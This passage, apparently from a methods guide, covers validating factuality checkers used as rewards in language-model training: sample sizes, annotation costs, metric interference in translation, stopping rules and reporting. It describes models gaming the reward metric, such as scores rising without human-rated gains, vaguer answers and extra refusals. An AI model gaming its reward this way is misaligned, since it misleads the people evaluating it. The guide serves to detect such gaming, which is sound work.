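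The formula assumes independent claims, but claims from the same answer often share a subject and a set of search results, so a checker that misjudges one is more likely to misjudge the others. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 give a factor of 1.4, or about 1,260 claims from 252 answers. The 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure the actual correlation. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

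Using the same prompts for both versions recovers some of this precision. If the checker tends to make errors on the same prompts in both versions, part of the noise cancels in the difference. If the two versions' results are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.3 across prompts, the variance of the difference falls by 30%, and so does the number of prompts required.

The most dangerous change is a fall in the share of accepted claims that people confirm, and a smaller sample is enough to detect it. Detecting a fall from 97% to 90% takes only about 190 independent accepted claims per model. This check does not measure how often the metric wrongly rejects claims, so it cannot replace the full one, but it is small enough to repeat during training.

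If the labels come from equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, the analysis has to weight them by how often the checker accepts claims in each model's ordinary answers. Otherwise, the agreement figure depends more on the sampling plan than on the model.

#### Annotation prices

Published prices per label differ by a factor of about 26. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid annotators $2 for a paragraph with about 21 claims, or roughly 10 cents per label. The annotators took three to five minutes per paragraph, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim. Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 per label to have each claim checked against web pages, or $7.50 per claim with three annotators.

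At Niwa and colleagues' price, checking 900 claims from each of two models would cost about $13,500 if every claim came from a different answer. With five claims per answer, more claims would be needed, and the cost would rise to about $18,900. The small check on accepted claims would cost about $2,900 for both models and about $1,400 for each later checkpoint.

The cheaper rate covers labeling whole paragraphs, which changes the required sample size. With 21 claims per answer and the same correlation of 0.1, each model would need three times as many claims, or about 2,700. Those claims would come from only 129 answers per model, and having one annotator label both models' answers would cost about $520. This could work for biographies with a good reference article, but annotators working this quickly are unlikely to catch subtle errors.

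Even on a tight budget, some claims need a second annotator, to show whether people simply find the tuned model's claims harder to judge. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* reports that agreement between two annotators was 74% for one model and about 85% for two others, based on ten paragraphs per model.

### Why a second metric is not enough

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a second automatic metric can replace human labels in machine translation. It uses the term "metric interference" for evaluating a system with the metric that shaped its outputs, or with a related one.

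In one experiment, a model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and one was chosen using a metric. The table shows results for English to Chinese. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality, like BLEURT, and chrF measures overlap with a reference translation, as BLEU does. The default method does not use a metric.

| Chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
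| Default method | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Translations chosen using a neural metric scored highest on that metric, but lower than the default translations on every other metric in the table. The translations may not have gotten worse, since BLEU and chrF also penalize good paraphrases. But human ratings of other systems showed a similar distortion. In a 2024 competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings.

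Choosing translations with BLEURT, a related metric, also inflated COMET's scores for individual translations relative to chrF, though less than choosing them with COMET did. The scores of COMET and BLEURT correlate at 0.75, probably because the two metrics have similar designs and training data.

Switching to another metric did not make the rankings more accurate either. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched the human rankings when comparing the COMET-based system with its competitors, with 1 as a perfect match. COMET scored 0.828, and three other neural metrics scored 0.820 to 0.822. A correction that estimated COMET's undistorted score from several other metrics also scored 0.828 in the main test, although versions built from different metrics and systems scored higher, up to 0.866.

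Interference was weaker when metrics were used to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained translation models on sets of 80,000 examples, using a different metric to select each set from a pool of 10 million. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had been used to select, but most metrics scored all of these models above one trained on random examples. The improvement over random selection was probably real, but the scores could not be used to determine which selection was best.

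Pombal and colleagues did not test preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so how much interference these cause remains unknown. Their results are a good reason not to evaluate the trained model with the training metric alone, and also show that one related metric is a poor replacement. A second checker is most useful if it differs from the training metric in its evidence, extraction and judging model, and if people have validated it on both versions of the model too.

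### When to repeat the check and when to stop

The full check is needed before training, after the supervised stage and on the final model, and again whenever the extraction model, the evidence source or the type of prompt changes. During reinforcement learning, the smaller check on accepted claims can run at checkpoints. Quality can peak and then fall while the reward keeps rising, so it makes sense to space these smaller checks by how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as well as by the number of steps.

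Between scheduled human checks, a few automatic counts can show when an extra human check is needed. These include answer length, claims per answer, refusals, repeated sentences and the share of text copied from sources. A sudden change in any of them means the metric is now scoring a different kind of text.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one, even if nothing has changed. The correction for multiple comparisons in *evalci* reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control by comparing two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must come from noise, so a difference between two versions of a model is evidence of change only if it is larger.

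That study also sets the largest acceptable change in advance and tests whether the real change is within that limit. Finding "no significant difference" in a small sample, such as 50 claims, is not a substitute, because small samples often show no significant change even when there is one. Showing that agreement has stayed within five points of 85%, with 80% power if it has not changed at all, takes about 870 independent claims per model.

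A run should stop if any of these limits, set before training, is crossed:

- The share of accepted claims that people confirm falls below the agreed minimum. In the earlier example, the minimum would have to be well above 66%, where the whole gain disappears.
- The score has risen since the last full check, but human-rated precision has not.
- The model loses more correct, relevant claims for each error it avoids than its users would accept.
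- The model refuses many questions that it used to answer correctly.

Researchers should use the confidence interval to judge whether a limit has been crossed, since a single estimate can cross it by chance. If the interval is too wide to tell, they can pause the run while annotators label more claims. If they stop the run, the safest choice is the last checkpoint that passed. They can also repair the checker and continue, but they then need new labels for both versions, because the old error rates no longer apply.

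### What to report beside precision

Amatya and colleagues recommend that factuality scores take relevance into account and come with claim counts and refusal rates. Fiedler adds that reports should give a judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and explain whether the models share any human labels. For a factuality metric used as a reward, a full report would include:

- supported, unsupported and unresolved claims per answer, before and after training;
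- the refusal rate and, for short questions, the numbers of correct and wrong answers;
- precision for all claims, for relevant claims and for those that answer the question directly;
- how often the tuned model is vaguer, and how many essential facts it omits;
- the gain in the automatic score next to the gain in human-rated precision on the same prompts;
- the checker's error rates for each version, along with agreement between annotators and the numbers of prompts and claims;
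- the evidence source, its date, the value of K and any part of the evaluation that also served in training.

A report without human labels for both versions of the model should conclude only that the tuned model scores higher on a particular metric. Godbole and Jia argue that a statement like "system A hallucinates less than system B" also requires people to validate the checker on claims from both systems.
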